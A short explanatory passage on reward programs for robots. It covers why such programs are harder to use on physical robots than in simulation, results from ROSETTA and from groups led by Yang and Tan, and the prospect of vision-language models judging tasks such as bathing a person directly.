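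A reward program is harder to use on a physical robot because the robot must use its cameras to estimate information that a simulator provides directly. *ROSETTA*'s policies for long tasks worked as well on a real arm as in simulation, but only when software had correctly located the objects. Yang and colleagues checked their generated rewards against recordings from a real robot but did not use them to train it. Many robotics projects instead reward only success or use a learned model to estimate progress. Tan and colleagues used such a model to train a real robot in about an hour.

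These research papers don't show how much companies rely on hand-written rewards in the general-purpose robots they are now developing. BIRD's researchers, some of them at Anthropic, expect that vision-language models may eventually give rewards directly, without writing a program, or control robots themselves. If a model judged a bath from video, nobody would have to program a reward term for every detail. The model would still have to detect soap left on the skin and a hand pressing too hard, and the pressure may not be visible.
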